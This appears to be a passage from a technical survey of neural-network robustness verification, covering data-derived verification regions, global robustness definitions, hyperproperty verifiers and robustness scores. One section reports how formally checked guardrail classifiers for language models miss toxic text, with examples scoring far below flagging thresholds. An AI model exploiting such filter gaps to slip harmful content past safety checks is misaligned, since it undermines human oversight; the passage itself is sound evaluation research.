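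### Sentences of the wrong class

A region built around robot questions may also contain other sentences, and a network verified on that region will mislabel them. To measure this, the team embedded 40,270 altered sentences from the other class of the robot dataset. In the worst case, 101 of them (0.25%), including "You a chump", fell inside verified boxes. The medical boxes contained none of the 12,709 sentences tested.

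Casadio and colleagues also report the share of boxes with at least one such sentence, which they call the embedding error. The highest value is 3 of 3,400 robot boxes, or 0.09%. The 3 boxes were all verified, but the 3,400 include unverified ones. Marabou verified 21.9% of the boxes for that network, about 744, so the rate among verified boxes is 0.4%. For the network without robust training, that rate is about 1%, or one verified box in 87.

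These rates are low partly because verification removes many of the bad boxes. If a box contains a sentence of the other class and the network labels that sentence correctly, the box fails verification. Such a box can pass and be counted only if the network mislabels the sentence.

The measure also misses rephrasings that had already changed class before the team drew a box around them. For example, Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. Two people each judged 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of sentences from the robot dataset. One found that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other found 24%. If one in five is wrong and the errors are independent, about two thirds of boxes with five such rephrasings contain at least one wrong sentence.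 This estimate is rough, because the sample was small and the judges often disagreed about which rephrasings were wrong, but it suggests that the problem is much larger than 0.09%.

### Clusters, and safety against one label

DeepSafe, the tool by Gopinath and colleagues, finds regions by clustering inputs with the same label, so it needs no rephrasings. Its main test used one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network and about 2.7 million labelled inputs of five numbers each. Clustering produced 7,100 groups with more than one input, and the researchers verified only the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours for each.

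The network passed completely on 18 clusters. On nine others the verifier ruled out some wrong labels and timed out on the rest, and on three it settled nothing. It found counterexamples in six. (These add up to 36, and the paper doesn't explain the other four.)

The 18 passes cover only about 5% of each Euclidean ball's volume, because the verifier checked only the part where the changes in the five inputs add up to no more than the radius. The network's developers advised the researchers to consider only counterexamples whose speeds and heading matched those of nearby, correctly labelled inputs. Two of the six failures disappeared under that restriction. The developers accepted the remaining counterexamples as genuine but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

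The nine partly settled clusters show why targeted robustness is useful. A verifier can prove that no input in a cluster receives a particular dangerous label, even if the full query times out.

DeepSafe's query, however, is stricter than a rule that the network must never answer with one particular wrong label. It checks whether the wrong label ever scores at least as high as the correct one. Suppose a green traffic light gets a score of 2 for green, 3 for red and 5 for yellow. The network answers "yellow", so it has not confused green with red, but the query still returns a counterexample because red outscores green. Ties aside, a "verified" verdict proves targeted robustness, but a network can have targeted robustness and still get a "falsified" verdict.

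On MNIST, none of the ten densest clusters was safe. In eight of them, the verifier found a counterexample for every wrong digit. In the other two, it found one for every wrong digit except the one that scored lowest at the centre. Choosing regions from data therefore doesn't guarantee that they are safe.

### Boxes without a centre, and coordinated changes

The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues treats all these boxes as one kind of region, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. If the limits are equally far from a given example in every direction, the box is an ℓ∞ ball. If they come from rephrasings, the box is like those described above. The limits can also come from what the variables mean, without a central example. For ACAS Xu, one might restrict the distance to the other aircraft to dangerously small values.

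The condition on the output is equally flexible. At such a distance, the network may give any answer except "clear of conflict". The framework can also join limits with "and", "or" and "not". A region made with "or" is usually several boxes, so a verifier may need a separate query for each. Otherwise the generalisation adds no work for a verifier, since query files already give separate limits for each input.

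A box cannot restrict inputs to changing together, because each input can vary independently within it. When a room gets darker, all the pixels of a photograph darken at once, but the smallest box containing this change also includes images in which only some pixels darken. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2025), presented at a software engineering conference in July 2026, calls robustness to coordinated changes structural robustness. Its tool, VeriS, handles changes that follow the same linear rule at every position and changes whose rule depends on the position.

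The two-pixel network with the labels "flat" and "edge" shows the difference. It fails CR in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around the grey image (0.5, 0.5), because the ball contains (0.7, 0.3). If both pixels must change by the same amount b, the image becomes (0.5 + b, 0.5 + b). The pixels stay equal, so the edge score stays at 0 and the label stays "flat" for every b between −0.2 and 0.2.

An ordinary verifier can check this if we put a small extra network in front of the original one that takes b as its only input and computes the two pixels from it. The query then has a single input interval, −0.2 to 0.2, and the verifier needs no modification. VeriS uses this approach and, together with existing verifiers, verified 78% of 5,508 problems with images, audio and medical data.

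*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) had already verified several kinds of image change directly. It proved robustness over ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as those proved by methods that first converted the change into a pixel distance. The choice of robustness definition can also alter the conclusion about a real system. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) found that a network was highly sensitive to noise but slightly less vulnerable to changes in brightness and contrast, which are common outdoors.

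### Safety filters for language models

Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model, because verifiers can't handle the language model itself. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. They trained three such classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew rotated boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 toxic examples.

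They verify only the last step, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. To find the lowest score in a box, one takes the lower limit of each number with a positive weight and the upper limit of each number with a negative weight. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the limits are 1 to 2 and 0 to 3, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. This calculation is exact and takes almost no time, even for a model with eight billion parameters.

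All three classifiers failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three have provable safety holes. But they also ran the classifiers on the examples themselves and found toxic ones with scores as low as 0.002, far below the thresholds for flagging text (between 0.37 and 0.80). One such example is enough to make the large box fail, so its failure only confirms what an ordinary test had already shown. Removing these known errors and reporting the share of smaller boxes that pass would be more informative.

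The boxes also miss many new toxic examples. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 examples contained only 23% of the 100 held-out examples. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the way the larger model spreads out harmful content, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. In any one direction, a new example has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier ones. Llama's representation has 4,096 numbers, so if the directions were independent, the box would contain only 44% of new examples even with perfectly representative data. For the standard small GPT-2, whose representation has 768 numbers, the same calculation gives 86%, and the team measured 83%.

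As an alternative, they fit bell-shaped distributions to the toxic examples and calculate how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold. The result is 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raises its figure to 100%, but then only 63% of the text it flags in a test is toxic, down from 93%. The fitted percentages depend heavily on how well the distribution fits. At the higher threshold, BERT caught 86 of 100 toxic test examples, which is hard to reconcile with the fitted 55%.

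### When the data have gaps

A region built from data can miss inputs unlike those in the data. If nobody in the dataset asks about robots in a particular slang, there may be no box around such questions. Worse, the region and the network can share a mistake because the network learned from the same data. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "invalid safety regions". The cluster's label matches the network's output, and the verifier confirms it, but some inputs in the region should have a different label.

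They respond by using only dense clusters, shrinking them, and asking experts about the results. They argue that clustering can be trusted close to known inputs, though not as a general classifier.

Casadio and colleagues accept that the problem is permanent for text, because no program can compute similarity of meaning exactly, so no embedding will be perfect. They want researchers to report coverage and embedding error next to the share of regions verified. For medical queries, they propose collecting a dataset of the most dangerous ones. Kezins and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover types of harm absent from their examples, and that the remedy is to collect examples of more types.

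Reporting coverage is a clear improvement because it shows the weakness of the small balls. But if the test sentences are altered versions of the same data, coverage can't show what that data is missing. Questions from new people would be a better test. Perturbation balls have the same problem, since their centres also come from a dataset, and small balls leave even more of the space unexamined.

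For text, a system can at least check whether a guarantee applies to an incoming sentence, by computing the sentence's embedding and testing whether it lies in a verified box. If it does, the proof already establishes the network's answer, and the system could return that answer without running the network. The network is needed for sentences outside the boxes, which no proof covers.

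## Robustness at chosen inputs and robustness everywhere

The verdicts so far cover regions around chosen inputs or data, but a network in use will receive many other inputs. No useful classifier can satisfy classification robustness (CR) around every possible input, so researchers have proposed several weaker definitions to replace this global form of CR.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the problem with a classifier that has one input and two labels. The five training points are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. A linear rule trained with a standard software library gives label 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least zero. The boundary is at about 0.6946, so the classifier labels all five points correctly.

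The safe radius of each training point is its distance from the boundary. It is 0.0054 at 0.7 and at least 0.29 at the other four points, so with ε = 0.005 the classifier passes CR at every training point. But at 0.6946 it fails CR for every ε, because inputs immediately to the left get the other label. With ε = 0.005, it fails on all inputs from 0.6896 to 0.6996, which is 1% of the range from 0 to 1. A test set of 100 inputs drawn uniformly from that range has about a 37% chance of including none of the failing inputs.

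### Why every classifier fails somewhere

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that global CR also fails for any classifier that uses at least two labels on real-valued inputs. If two inputs a and b have different labels, the straight line from a to b contains a point z where the label first changes. Every ball around z contains inputs with a's label and inputs with another label, so at least one of them has a different label from z. CR therefore fails at z for every ε, and so global CR fails too.

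The chain of small steps described earlier showed that global CR forces a single label on a connected domain. The new proof also shows that the same input, z, fails for every ε. It doesn't show that z is realistic. For example, every image on the line between a 3 and an 8 is a blend of the two.

The proof also assumes that the whole line belongs to the domain. If inputs between 0.4 and 0.7 never occurred in the example, two inputs with different labels would be at least 0.3 apart, and global CR would hold for every ε below 0.3. Restricting the domain to meaningful images would require a formula for the set of such images, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness* that this formula generally doesn't exist.

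Digital images have a finite number of brightness levels. If ε is smaller than one level, the ball contains only the image itself and CR holds automatically. For any larger ε, changing one pixel by one level at a time can turn image a into image b, and the label must change at some step.

Izza and Marques-Silva confirmed this on 13 binarised networks, eight trained on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. The internal signals of binarised networks take only two values, which makes the networks easier to translate into logic. For each network, a solver found two images that differed in a single input value but had different labels. It also found such a pair for each network under the ℓ∞ distance. Most searches took under six seconds, and the slowest took 158 seconds.

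The ℓ∞ radius for MNIST was 0.62, because these networks round brightness to steps of 0.61 and a smaller ball would contain no new inputs. People could redraw most digits within a radius of 0.4, so a change of label at 0.62 doesn't indicate a poor network. The single-value pairs are more striking, though the solver could pick any two images, including noise.

In a 2025 conference version of the paper, Izza and Marques-Silva used Marabou to test five ordinary networks. On three, it found a pair within 51 seconds, even at ε = 0.001. On two convolutional networks, it timed out after an hour at ε = 0.1, so it could not prove or disprove a statement that the theorem had already shown to be false.

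Bisection can find such a pair without a verifier. It starts with two images that the network labels differently and runs the network on the image halfway between them. The midpoint's label differs from that of at least one of the two, so the midpoint and that image become the new pair, and the process repeats. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the images are at most 0.0625 apart after four halvings and less than 0.001 apart after ten. The experiments therefore measure how quickly a solver finds a pair that must exist, and they can't distinguish a robust network from a fragile one.

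### Whether local verdicts are wrong

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much stronger conclusion from the proof. They observe that the verification competition takes its inputs from datasets, and write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". The 2025 version is milder in places, calling the usual experiments "inconclusive" where the 2023 version called them "misguided", but it keeps this sentence.

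The sentence doesn't follow from the proof. In the paper's example, the local verdict at 0.7 with ε = 0.005 is that every input from 0.695 to 0.705 has label 1. This is true because the boundary at 0.6946 lies outside that ball, and the failure at 0.6946 concerns a different ball.

Their formal definition of local robustness specifies the input it applies to, but the quoted sentence omits that input. Without it, "the classifier is locally robust" can only mean that CR holds everywhere, which is false. But a competition query specifies its region, and a "verified" verdict covers only that region. Izza and Marques-Silva also make the narrower point that it is a mistake to read a list of such verdicts as a statement about all inputs, and they are right about that.

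Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that nobody can certify a classifier with more than one label as robust. They are responding to a 2019 definition by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues. Under that definition, a classifier counts as certifiably robust when it is easy to prove, whichever input x one picks, that its label stays the same "within some set around x". Izza and Marques-Silva translate this into a formula that uses the same ε for all inputs, so their proof applies to it.

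The wording also allows a different radius for each input. In the example, the certificate radius could be just under 0.2946 for 0.4 and just under 0.0054 for 0.7. Every input except the boundary itself would then have a certificate with a positive radius, but certificates near the boundary would cover almost nothing.

### Four weaker global definitions

The repairs below all compare two inputs x and x′ that are at most ε apart. The margin is again the gap between the two highest scores, and confidence is the highest probability after a softmax.

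| Repair | What must hold for all x and x′ at most ε apart |
|---|---|
| Bounded change | no score differs by more than δ |
| Abstention | label(x) = label(x′), or the network abstains on x or x′ |
| Confidence threshold | if confidence(x) > κ, then label(x) = label(x′) |
| Margin threshold | if margin(x) ≥ m, then label(x) = label(x′) |

**Bounded change.** Global standard robustness (SR), which Katz and colleagues used in 2017, allows the label to change at a boundary as long as the scores change gradually. Their tool, Reluplex, could check it only on networks with a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness. They recommended a local version for the time being and tested it at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. With an input distance of 0.018, three inputs passed when the limit on the score change was 0.01, four passed at 0.02, and all five passed at 0.03. One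 of those proofs took more than ten hours on a single machine.

Like Izza and Marques-Silva, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that limiting score changes doesn't guarantee a stable label. The other three repairs define robustness by labels again, with exceptions near decision boundaries.

Klas Leino and colleagues proposed the abstention definition of robustness in 2021. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write it as a formula with an extra class that means "not robust here". They suggest that it may suit some applications better than bounded change because it allows a network to be unstable on meaningless noise.

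The network can decide when to abstain from its margin and a Lipschitz bound L on its scores. Its label can't change at any distance below margin / (2L), so if it abstains whenever the margin is 2Lε or less, every label it does give is stable throughout the ball of radius ε. The definition then holds for all inputs without a separate query for each one. (A threshold of Lε would be enough for the definition alone. If x and x′ had different labels and both margins were above Lε, the difference between the two classes' scores would have to change by more than 2Lε, which is impossible.)

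The network must abstain often when L is large, either because its scores are steep or because the estimate of L is loose, so this repair works best if training keeps L small. A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so a "verified" verdict is uninformative unless it comes with the abstention rate.

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) require the label to be stable only where the network's confidence is above a threshold. They argue that a good network should have low confidence near a decision boundary. They replace the softmax with a piecewise-linear approximation because the verifier Marabou can't handle softmax.

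Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data. One network classifies credit applicants in a German dataset as good or bad risks. For this network, Marabou found counterexamples for κ below 0.7 and proved robustness for κ above 0.75. They report that above this threshold the network is robust "for all input distances".

That last detail suggests that the proof holds only because no input exceeds the 75% confidence threshold. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels. If some input had a confidence above 75%, an input with the other label, perhaps far away, would form a counterexample with it at a large enough ε. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass in this way, but they don't report how many inputs exceed 75%.

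For the other three networks, they report robustness at all confidences above 50%. Two of these networks have only two labels, so their confidence never falls below 50% and a threshold of 50% excludes only exact ties. This makes the definition almost the same as global CR, which the impossibility proof rules out for any network that uses both labels on real-valued inputs. Perhaps these networks give every input the same label. The one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year is 77% accurate, and about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn less, so a constant answer would do nearly as well. It may also be that most input features are categories, which a small ε does not allow to change.

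The remaining network, trained on data about criminal defendants, has three labels, so the softmax approximation can be off by up to 0.171. The soundness theorem applies only if the approximate confidence is above 50%, so it covers true confidences above about 67%, not the whole range above 50%.

**Margin threshold.** Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin in place of confidence and compute, for one class at a time, the smallest threshold m for which the definition holds. This gives a number instead of a pass or fail, as the safe radius does for a single input. Their perturbations include ℓ∞ changes and six others, such as rotating an image or brightening all its pixels equally.

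Their tool, VHAGaR, narrows a lower and an upper bound on the smallest m. If it finds an image with a margin of 10 whose label a perturbation changes, the smallest m is above 10. If it proves that no such image has a margin of 15 or more, the smallest m is at most 15. The search can stop at any time and still return a valid range. With a limit of three hours, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

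One example tests whether blackening a 3-by-3 square at the centre of an MNIST image can change its label from "2" to "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold. Methods that tested individual images, either from the dataset or random ones, gave a threshold only a third as high. Across all the experiments, VHAGaR's lower bound was on average 9.2 times the one obtained from dataset images. A developer who used the test set to choose a safety threshold would therefore have set it far too low for a guarantee over all inputs.

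However, "all inputs" includes noise. If a meaningless image determines the threshold m, then m may be much higher than real images require. A proof for all images covers the real ones, but a counterexample may be irrelevant to them.

### One classifier judged by each repair

Two versions of the classifier with the boundary at 0.6946 show how much the repairs' results can differ. The first gives label 1 the score h(x) and label 0 the score −h(x), where h(x) = 0.466x − 0.3237 is half the learned rule. The second multiplies both scores by 1,000. This changes no input's label, so the labels within each ball also stay the same. The table compares the two versions on inputs from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.005.

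| Global definition | Original scores | Scores × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CR | fails | fails |
| Bounded change, δ = 0.01 | holds | fails |
| Abstention at margins up to 2Lε | holds, abstains on 1% of inputs | holds, abstains on the same 1% |
| Confidence threshold, κ = 0.75 | holds, no input qualifies | fails |
| Smallest margin threshold | about 0.0047 | about 4.7 |

With the original scores, confidence never rises above 66%, so no input is tested and the confidence definition holds trivially. After the scores are multiplied, the input 0.697 has label 1 with about 90% confidence, while 0.692, 0.005 away, has label 0. The abstention verdict doesn't change because L grows by the same factor as the margins.

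An engineer comparing how two networks assign labels should therefore be wary of a fixed δ, κ or m. These thresholds are more useful if the rest of the system uses the scores. In that case the multiplied scores really are worse, because they hide the uncertainty near the boundary.

Even without rescaling, two inputs can also have the same margin but different confidence. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the top class a score of 1 and each of the others 0 on one input. The margin is 1, but the confidence is only 23%. On a second input, eight of the others score far below 0, so the margin is still 1 but the confidence is about 73%. If a small perturbation changes the label of the first input, and no other input makes the network fail, the network fails with a margin threshold of 1 but passes with a confidence threshold of 50%.

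### Comparing two runs

A local query fixes the centre of the ball. If the network labels that centre "7", any input in the ball with another label is a counterexample, and a verifier can recognise it from one run of the network. A global query has no fixed centre, so only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample, as Boetius and Leue explain. This makes global robustness a hyperproperty, which is computer scientists' term for a requirement that relates several runs of the same program.

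Boetius and Leue show how to give such a query to an ordinary verifier. They add a small network that takes an input x and an offset between −ε and ε for each input value, adds them, and clips the result to the allowed range to get x′. Two copies of the original network then process x and x′, and a third part compares their outputs. For bounded change, this part subtracts the largest difference in any score from δ, and the verifier checks that the result is never negative. This works with verifiers that accept networks with branching paths, such as α,β-CROWN.

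Two copies have twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of combinations, to about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues say the main difficulty is the size of the domain, because more ReLUs can switch over a whole domain than in a small ball.

Bounding each copy separately also loses the connection between them. In the small classifier, h ranges from −0.324 to 0.142, so separate bounds allow the two copies to differ by as much as 0.466. If the verifier tracks the difference directly, it can prove that inputs 0.005 apart change h by at most 0.466 × 0.005, or 0.0023. This second bound is 200 times tighter and proves bounded change with δ = 0.01, which the first does not.

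SABRE, the 2026 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, builds on this idea. It tracks the difference between each ReLU's inputs in the two runs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by the sign of one of these differences. On ACAS Xu, this settled 67 problems that an earlier method without splitting had left open, whereas splitting on the state of individual ReLUs settled at most 12. On CIFAR-10, splitting on differences settled 23 and splitting on ReLU states settled 31.

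SABRE runs the earlier method first. Together they settled 319 of 817 problems (39%) on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Each problem limits the change in one output, so solving it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

For the image networks, "global" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Both inputs must lie in a box around one chosen image, where no pixel differs from that image by more than 12/256, or about 0.05. The verifier compares every pair of inputs in this box that are at most 3/256 apart, but its result doesn't extend to images outside the box. Only the ACAS Xu problems cover the wider operating ranges defined in the original benchmark, and SABRE and the earlier method settled 109 of those 230 problems.

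Fukuda and colleagues also measured how the difficulty grows with the size of the region. They took 45 problems and varied the share of input values that could change. When an eighth of the values could change, an average of 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs in the two copies could switch, and SABRE settled 41 problems. When all the values could change, 406 ReLUs could switch, and SABRE settled 24 problems.

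## Scores for a whole network built from single-input verdicts

Global queries are still too hard for most networks, so researchers usually verify a sample of single inputs and combine the verdicts into one score. The most common score is the share of inputs for which the network is robust at a fixed ε. This is called robust accuracy, or certified accuracy if a verifier proved the robustness. A network that fails right beside an input gets the same score as one that fails only at the edge of the ε-ball.

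The safe radius keeps this information. For classification robustness (CR), it is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. A verifier can find it by repeated queries, because a network that passes at one ε also passes at every smaller one. If a query at ε = 0.2 returns a counterexample and the network passes at 0.1, the next query can test 0.15. Each answer halves the range in which the safe radius can lie.

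### Frequency and severity

In 2016 Bastani and colleagues proposed two scores based on the safe radius. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose safe radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average safe radius of those inputs, so a lower value is worse.

Suppose we measure the safe radii of two networks at four inputs each. Network A has radii of 0.01, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and network B has radii of 0.06, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.2.

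| ε | A: frequency | A: severity | B: frequency | B: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.01 | 0% | no failures |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.15 | 100% | 0.13 |

At ε = 0.05, B does not fail at all, so it is the safer network if perturbations never exceed that size. If they often reach 0.1, A keeps its label at three inputs and B at only two, but A's one failure is much more severe. At ε = 0.2, every input counts as a failure, and A has the better severity because its three large radii outweigh the small one.

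Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. They measured both on LeNet, an MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy, at an ε of 20 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.08. Computing exact safe radii was too slow, so they searched only the region around each image in which no ReLU changes state. The network is linear there, so a standard solver can find the nearest counterexample within the region. A nearer one may exist outside the region, so the method can overestimate a safe radius and underestimate the frequency.

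They compared this search with the older one that Szegedy and colleagues used to discover adversarial examples, and retrained LeNet on the counterexamples from each.

| Network | Frequency, older search | Frequency, new search |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older search | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the new search | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Each retrained network looks best under the search that supplied its training examples. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the second network had overfitted to the older search. A third, simpler attack found a counterexample for only one of the 10,000 test images. The measured frequency for the original network at a single ε thus ranged from 0.01% to 7.15%, and the true value could be higher.

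The better search also made failures look less severe. On the original network, the average radius rose from 11.9 to 12.4 brightness levels, probably because the additional counterexamples were further from their inputs.

On CIFAR-10, a network with 91.31% accuracy had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 levels, about 1% of the brightness range. Retraining lowered the frequency only to 59.6% and raised the severity only to 3.88 levels.

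### The distribution of safe radii

Plotting the frequency at every ε avoids the need to choose one and shows the whole distribution of safe radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025) for 12 MNIST networks that had not been robustly trained. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, left out any that a network misclassified, and tested values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

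The researchers ran two queries at a time, at different values of ε. If the network fails at the smaller ε, the larger one doesn't need to be checked, and if it passes at the larger ε, the smaller one doesn't. On the training images, finding one safe radius took about 12 queries and almost two hours on average. In 61 of 2,301 cases, some values between the largest ε that passed and the smallest that failed remained unsettled, usually because a query had run out of time or memory. In those cases, the researchers used the largest ε they had proved safe.

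The ranking of two of the networks reverses as ε grows. On the training images at ε = 0.012, a common setting in earlier work, the network "net" passes on 100% of images and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At ε = 0.04, "net" passes on 49% and "relu_4_1024" on 66%. If a study reports just one of these settings, the choice of setting determines which network looks more robust.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the safe radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Bosman and colleagues suggest that a modest sample may therefore be enough to estimate robustness on new images.

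This seems reasonable for typical images but not for the most fragile ones. A sample of 100 images contains on average one from the most fragile 1%, so it gives little evidence about the shape of the curve there. The statistical test also only failed to reject the log-normal shape, which does not confirm it. If the researchers fitted the curve to the same images they tested it on, the standard version of the test is too lenient.

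Networks trained to resist attacks mostly did not follow this shape, and their distributions were harder to measure. For one convolutional MNIST network trained against PGD attacks, the verifier left some values of ε unsettled on nearly 99% of test images. The average gap between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest with a known counterexample was 0.053, more than four times the common setting of 0.012. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against a simpler attack, the verifier settled no queries on 54% of test images. A curve drawn from the largest ε proved safe for each image therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

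Even the full distribution does not show which inputs are fragile. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test images by safe radius for each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two networks was 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For "net" and "relu_4_1024" it was 0.13. Two networks with identical distributions could therefore fail on different images, which matters if some inputs, such as stop signs, are more important than others.

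Leaving out misclassified images can also make an inaccurate network look better than it is. The least accurate of the 12 networks classifies 75.7% of test images correctly. If it were robust at all of those images, this method would give it a robust accuracy of 100%, even though it misclassifies almost a quarter of the test set.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed alone affects certified accuracy. They trained ten MNIST networks with the same design and different seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query. They did the same for networks that detect frost in images of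 the Martian surface.

| MNIST, ε | Average share verified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical network lies from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 28.9 points means that two networks trained in the same way would differ by about 33 points on average. On the Mars data, most standard deviations were around 6 points, for an average difference of about 7. Le and Cao compare this variation with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements range from 2 to 10 points. None of the 11 reports a confidence interval. A gain of this size could easily be luck if it comes from one training run per method.

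The MNIST figure probably overstates the difference between the networks, though. Around ε = 0.007, the average share verified falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε. A network whose safe radii were all larger by 0.001, or about 14%, would therefore score about 30 points higher. Comparing the networks' median safe radii would show only a moderate difference.

Timeouts may also contribute, because Le and Cao count only queries the verifier proved within five minutes. Their MNIST networks average 22.3% at ε = 0.008, while the two networks in the Bosman study passed on 93% and 100% of images at the larger ε = 0.012. The designs differ, but the large gap suggests that some seeds produced networks that were hard to verify rather than fragile.

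On the Mars data, much of the variation could come from the small number of images. If all ten networks were equally robust and each image had a 60% chance of passing, their scores on 100 images would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Only the result at the largest ε, 11.8 points, is far above this. Le and Cao trained all their networks without any robustness method, so the variation may differ for the methods in the 11 papers.

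Each network was scored separately on two halves of the 100 images to test whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.966 on MNIST. On the Mars data it fell as low as 0.311, so a network that did well on one half often did no better than the others on the second.

Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification, because this amounts to tuning the network on the test images. The objection applies to claims about a training method. If an engineer picks the best of ten networks and deploys it, every proof about that network remains valid, but its score must be measured again on other images.

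### Allowing rare violations

Under the scores so far, an input fails if the ball contains even one counterexample. Probabilistic robustness requires only that most perturbations keep the label, and the user sets the share of violations to tolerate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this definition as a compromise between average-case and worst-case requirements.

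The one-input network from earlier shows how the two requirements can disagree. It assigns label B below 0.5 and A above. Around the input 0.59 with ε = 0.1, the ball runs from 0.49 to 0.69, and 5% of it lies below 0.5. The input fails CR, with a safe radius of 0.09. If perturbations are uniform, the input passes a definition that tolerates label changes in up to 10% of the ball and fails one that tolerates only 1%.

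There are also two ways to combine such probabilities into a score. One is to average them, and the other is to count the share of inputs whose violations stay within a limit. For example, suppose the test set contains 0.59 and the four earlier inputs, 0.55, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. The network keeps its label on 95% of the ball around 0.59, on 75% of the ball around 0.55, and everywhere in the other three balls. The average is 94%. With a limit of 5% violations, the second score is 80%. By comparison, 60% of the inputs pass CR.

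*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of probabilistic score for 229 networks, along with accuracy under attack. The table shows two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The noise columns give the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under uniform noise, and the last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks.

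| Training | Accuracy | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.08 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network withstands almost all small random noise but no determined attack. Casadio and colleagues found a similar gap between random samples and attacks in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks improves resistance to noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise.

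Part of that conclusion depends on which images count. The noise scores leave out images that the network misclassifies even without noise, while the attack scores include them. To count those images as failures in both, we multiply each noise score by the network's accuracy. At radius 0.03, the ordinary network then scores 92.6% and the network trained against attacks scores 83.5%, so the order reverses. At radius 0.08, the scores are 72.3% and 82.1%, and the second network is ahead again. The ordinary network would be the better choice for someone who expects only slight noise.

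Training can also target probabilistic robustness directly. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) give less weight to the perturbed images with the highest loss, so that training does not concentrate on the worst cases. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness, a measure they credit to Webb and colleagues (2018). These gains do not necessarily improve worst-case verdicts, which depend on the cases that receive less weight.

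Lowering the tolerance, the largest share of the ball around an input that may have another label, brings the definition closer to the worst-case one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a network that recognises handwritten characters, using characters generated by a program that imitates human handwriting. They estimated that about 95% of the characters passed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 86% at 10⁻¹⁰, and 74% at 10⁻¹⁵.

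Random sampling cannot detect violations that rare, so Li and colleagues approach them in stages. They draw 200 perturbations, keep the 20 that come closest to changing the label, and generate new ones that are at least as close. Each round narrows the search to about a tenth of the previous region, so 15 rounds narrow it to about 10⁻¹⁵ of the ball. In their largest run, they did this for only 60 of 800 characters and predicted the results for the rest from how the scores varied under random perturbations. The results are statistical estimates and do not prove anything about a particular character.

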